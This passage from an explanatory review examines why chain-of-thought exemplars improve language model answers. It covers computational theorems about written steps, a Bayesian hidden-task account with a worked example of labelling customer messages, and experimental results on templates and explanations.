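Their most useful control separated the information in the steps from the computation that writing them allows. They trained models to predict the order after every move, but the models could not read these predictions back. These models learned from the same partial results as models that wrote steps, yet they did little better than guessing. In the same control, shallow models did well at adding numbers modulo 7, which a machine can do in parallel, unless the list was long.

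Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T chain-of-thought steps can imitate any circuit of T logic gates. At each step, it looks up the values that feed into the next gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. This explains why dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, since a dot doesn't record an intermediate result.

### Do the theorems cover school mathematics?

These proofs apply to problems whose size grows without limit. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, far fewer than the number of layers in a modern model, so the theorems do not rule out a model solving it in one forward pass.

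Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, shows this gap for a related theorem. For Qwen2.5-7B, the theorem guarantees failure only when the prompt's length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush then tested whether the theory's general idea holds anyway by comparing reasoning with direct answers on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B (comparison C). Kurtulush registered the predictions in advance, although some results for one model were already in.

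Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, and by 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of exam questions that mostly require knowledge. On the math problems, direct answers became less accurate as the number of sequential steps increased, while the accuracy of answers given after reasoning stayed about the same. Reasoning did not lower accuracy on the exam questions, though the theory had also suggested that it might.

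The results for programming problems are harder to explain. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 23 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 9, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 29. Kurtulush attributes this to model size, but the two smaller models are almost the same size, and reasoning helped one and hurt the other. The classification of the tasks is also rough. When another model labelled individual questions by the kind of computation they need, its agreement with Kurtulush's labels was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and the target was 0.7.

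The number of sequential steps thus predicts when reasoning helps, but probably because of what models have learned in training to do in one pass, not because of a hard limit. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes a rival explanation for short problems, a theory by Prystawski, Li and Goodman that written steps lead the model from the question to the answer through pieces of related information. That could help even when a problem is shallow enough to solve in one pass.

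None of these theories concerns the exemplars themselves. Feng and colleagues state that they study why writing out steps works, not which prompt gets a model to write them. In their theory, an exemplar with an explanation and "Let's think step by step" are equally good if they lead the model to write the same steps.

### Exemplars as evidence about the task

A prompt can leave the task unclear. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Albert Einstein was", which a model might complete with "German". If the prompt first identifies Nikola Tesla as an inventor and Marie Curie as a chemist, the model can infer that it should name an occupation.

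Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, extend this idea to explained exemplars. They treat the task as hidden and the exemplars as evidence about it. Write θ for a candidate task and π(θ) for how probable the model considers it before it sees any exemplars. After exemplars s₁ to sₙ, Bayes' rule gives

π(θ | s₁, …, sₙ) ∝ π(θ) × p(s₁ | θ) × … × p(sₙ | θ),

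where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The new question q can shift these probabilities too. With P for the exemplars, as before, the probability of an answer a is

p(a | P, q) = Σ_θ p(a | q, θ) × π(θ | P, q).

The model in effect answers the question under every candidate task and weights each answer by how probable the task is.

Explanations matter because they change p(sᵢ | θ). A plain exemplar can rule out a task only through its answer, and two tasks often give the same answer. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the task is to double a country's telephone code. The plain exemplars give 2 for the United States and 66 for France, and GPT-3.5 could not work out the answer for Japan. When the exemplars also stated each country's code, such as 1 for the United States, GPT-3.5 wrote that Japan's code is 81 and answered 162.

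### A worked example with two rules

Suppose a company labels customer messages "urgent" or "not urgent", and a model assigns probabilities to two possible rules for the labels. The deadline rule marks a message urgent if the customer needs something by a certain date, and the anger rule marks it urgent if the customer is angry. The company uses the deadline rule, but the model initially gives that rule a probability of 0.2 and the anger rule 0.8. The numbers in this example are invented.

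Many angry customers also have deadlines, so the labels are weak evidence of which rule applies. If each exemplar's label has a probability of 0.9 under the deadline rule and 0.6 under the anger rule, each plain exemplar multiplies the odds in favour of the deadline rule by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

An exemplar can also include an explanation, such as "The customer needs a reply by Friday." If the probability of such an explanation, given the label, is 0.4 under the deadline rule and 0.1 under the anger rule, an explained exemplar multiplies the odds by (0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1) = 6.

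| Exemplars | Probability of the deadline rule, plain | Probability of the deadline rule, explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.997 |
| 8 | 0.86 | over 0.999 |

Two explained exemplars have the same effect as about nine plain ones, and this difference can change the answer. Suppose a polite message with a deadline is "urgent" with a probability of 0.9 under the deadline rule and 0.2 under the anger rule. After two plain exemplars, the model gives the deadline rule a probability of 0.36 and the anger rule 0.64. The probability of "urgent" is then 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.45, so the model answers "not urgent". After two explained exemplars, the rules have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The probability of "urgent" is then 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.83, so the model answers "urgent".

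An explanation that fits both rules equally well, such as "This message needs a quick reply", leaves the multiplier at 1.5. An explanation that fits the wrong rule better does harm even if it is true. If the explanations mention that the customer sounds annoyed, and this is four times as probable under the anger rule as under the deadline rule, each exemplar multiplies the odds of the deadline rule by 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. After two exemplars, the probability of the deadline rule is 0.03.

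### What Hu and colleagues proved

The table shows a general pattern, which is that the odds against the wrong task grow exponentially with the number of exemplars. Hu and colleagues proved a bound of this form:

error ≤ C × e^(−λn) + error left over from training.

Here λ measures how much exemplars of the right task differ from exemplars of the most similar wrong task. C is larger when there are more wrong tasks to rule out, when the explanations have more steps, and when the right task was rarer in training.

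They also proved that explained exemplars do at least as well as plain ones on average over all the tasks in the training data. This does not hold for every task, which they showed by inventing one in which GPT-4 had to add or subtract the longitudes of two cities. They tested it on 200 questions, with ten exemplars in each prompt.

| Text before the answer in each exemplar | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
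| None | 59.5 |
| Longitude of the first city | 70.5 |
| Longitudes of both cities, and how to use them | 81.5 |
| Population facts | 2.5 |
| Population facts and the first longitude | 66.0 |
| Population facts and both longitudes | 80.0 |

Mentioning one longitude produced half of the full gain, perhaps because it revealed what the task was about. The population facts were true but nearly eliminated the model's accuracy. An ideal reasoner could have ignored them, since the prompt still contained all ten answers. GPT-4 may have taken them as a sign that population mattered, and the explanations about annoyed customers may have had a similar effect.

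The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The model's training data came from the same family of tasks, and the model learned it closely.
- The right task was among them and differs from every wrong one by at least a minimum amount.
- The exemplars are independent of one another once the task is fixed.
- The new question comes from the same task as the exemplars, although a later result allows for a mild mismatch.

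Under these assumptions, the order of the exemplars should not matter, but Chung and colleagues changed GPT-5.2's geometry score by almost 8 points by reordering 16 exemplars. Falck and others raised a similar objection after finding that GPT-3.5 does not behave as a Bayesian reasoner should. In the journal version, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reply that commercial models may not satisfy their assumptions about training. In that case, the finding would not contradict the theorem, but the theorem might not apply to the models people use.

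### The predictions against the trials

Both theories fit the results on GSM8K. The problems need several steps in sequence, so writing out the steps should help a great deal, and it does. But the question already makes the task clear, so exemplars should add little once a model writes steps without them. Cheng and colleagues found this with the Qwen2.5 models.

Putting the answer before the explanation distinguishes the two theories, because it removes the extra computation but keeps the evidence about the task. In this order, explanations still improved text-davinci-002's answers on Ye and Durrett's puzzles, which fits the hidden-task theory. They did not improve LaMDA's answers on mathematics, which also fits, because the task was already clear.

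The theories can also explain why models tolerate invalid steps. A senseless explanation still gets the model to write steps, and the model computes the answer in its own steps. The explanation is also still far more likely to come from an arithmetic task than any other. With many exemplars, however, evidence for a different task accumulates. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that the task is to reason with plus and minus swapped, and each false exemplar multiplies those odds by 10. After four exemplars, the probability is about 9%. After 40, it is practically 100%. Yang and colleagues saw this pattern in 2025. False steps did almost no harm in short prompts but halved accuracy with 40 exemplars.

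Neither theory predicts the findings that reasoning can make a model worse at learning an artificial grammar or recognising a face, because extra steps can only add to what a model can compute. The proofs show what is possible for some set of weights, but the worse performance comes from what trained models actually write.

The hidden-task theory also implies that explanations should matter less as exemplars accumulate, because exemplars without explanations eventually identify the task too. Hu and colleagues trained small transformers on decision trees and found that error fell faster with explained exemplars, but was about the same with either kind at 100 exemplars. Chung and colleagues found the opposite pattern: having the right explanations mattered slightly with 128 exemplars but not with 16. However, they replaced the explanations instead of removing them, so their trial is an imperfect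 test of this prediction.

The most practical prediction, that explanations should help when the labelling rule is unclear, remains largely untested. The telephone codes are only one example. The dementia trial had no plain exemplars for comparison, and in Dhaini and colleagues' trial, explanations from the wrong task also helped on sarcasm and Boolean formulas. A direct test would use the same questions in two conditions, label them by an obvious rule in one and an unusual rule in the other, and measure how much explanations improve the answers in each.

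### What the theories imply about templates

Under both theories, an explanation's effect does not depend on who or what wrote it. A template should therefore work as well as human prose if it leads the model to write the same intermediate results and gives it the same evidence about the task.

A keyword template gives the model no partial result to build on, unlike a template with slots for intermediate results. In the longitude task, the explanations that raised accuracy to 80% include sentences of the form "London has longitude: 0", which a program could fill in from a list. Explanations probably don't need full sentences either, since terse drafts kept most of GPT-4o's gain on GSM8K.

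The fixed wording of a template gives limited evidence about the task because it is the same in every exemplar. Only the slots add new information each time. Hu and colleagues tested a similar case by training small transformers to imitate simple neural networks from exemplars. The error fell much faster than with plain exemplars when each exemplar included the network's intermediate values, which change with the input. Including the network's output weights, which stay the same, helped only slightly.

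Well-chosen key words can still reveal the rule. For the customer messages, a template that lists "by" and "Friday" points to the deadline rule almost as clearly as a sentence would, while one that lists "customer" and "please" does not. Relevant key words beat random ones by only about 3 points on Mistral-7B, which the theory would explain if the questions and answers already made the task fairly clear. The theory also gives one reason to prefer ordinary prose, because it assumes that the model has learned how probable an explanation is under each task, and training data probably contains few sentences like AMPLIFY's.
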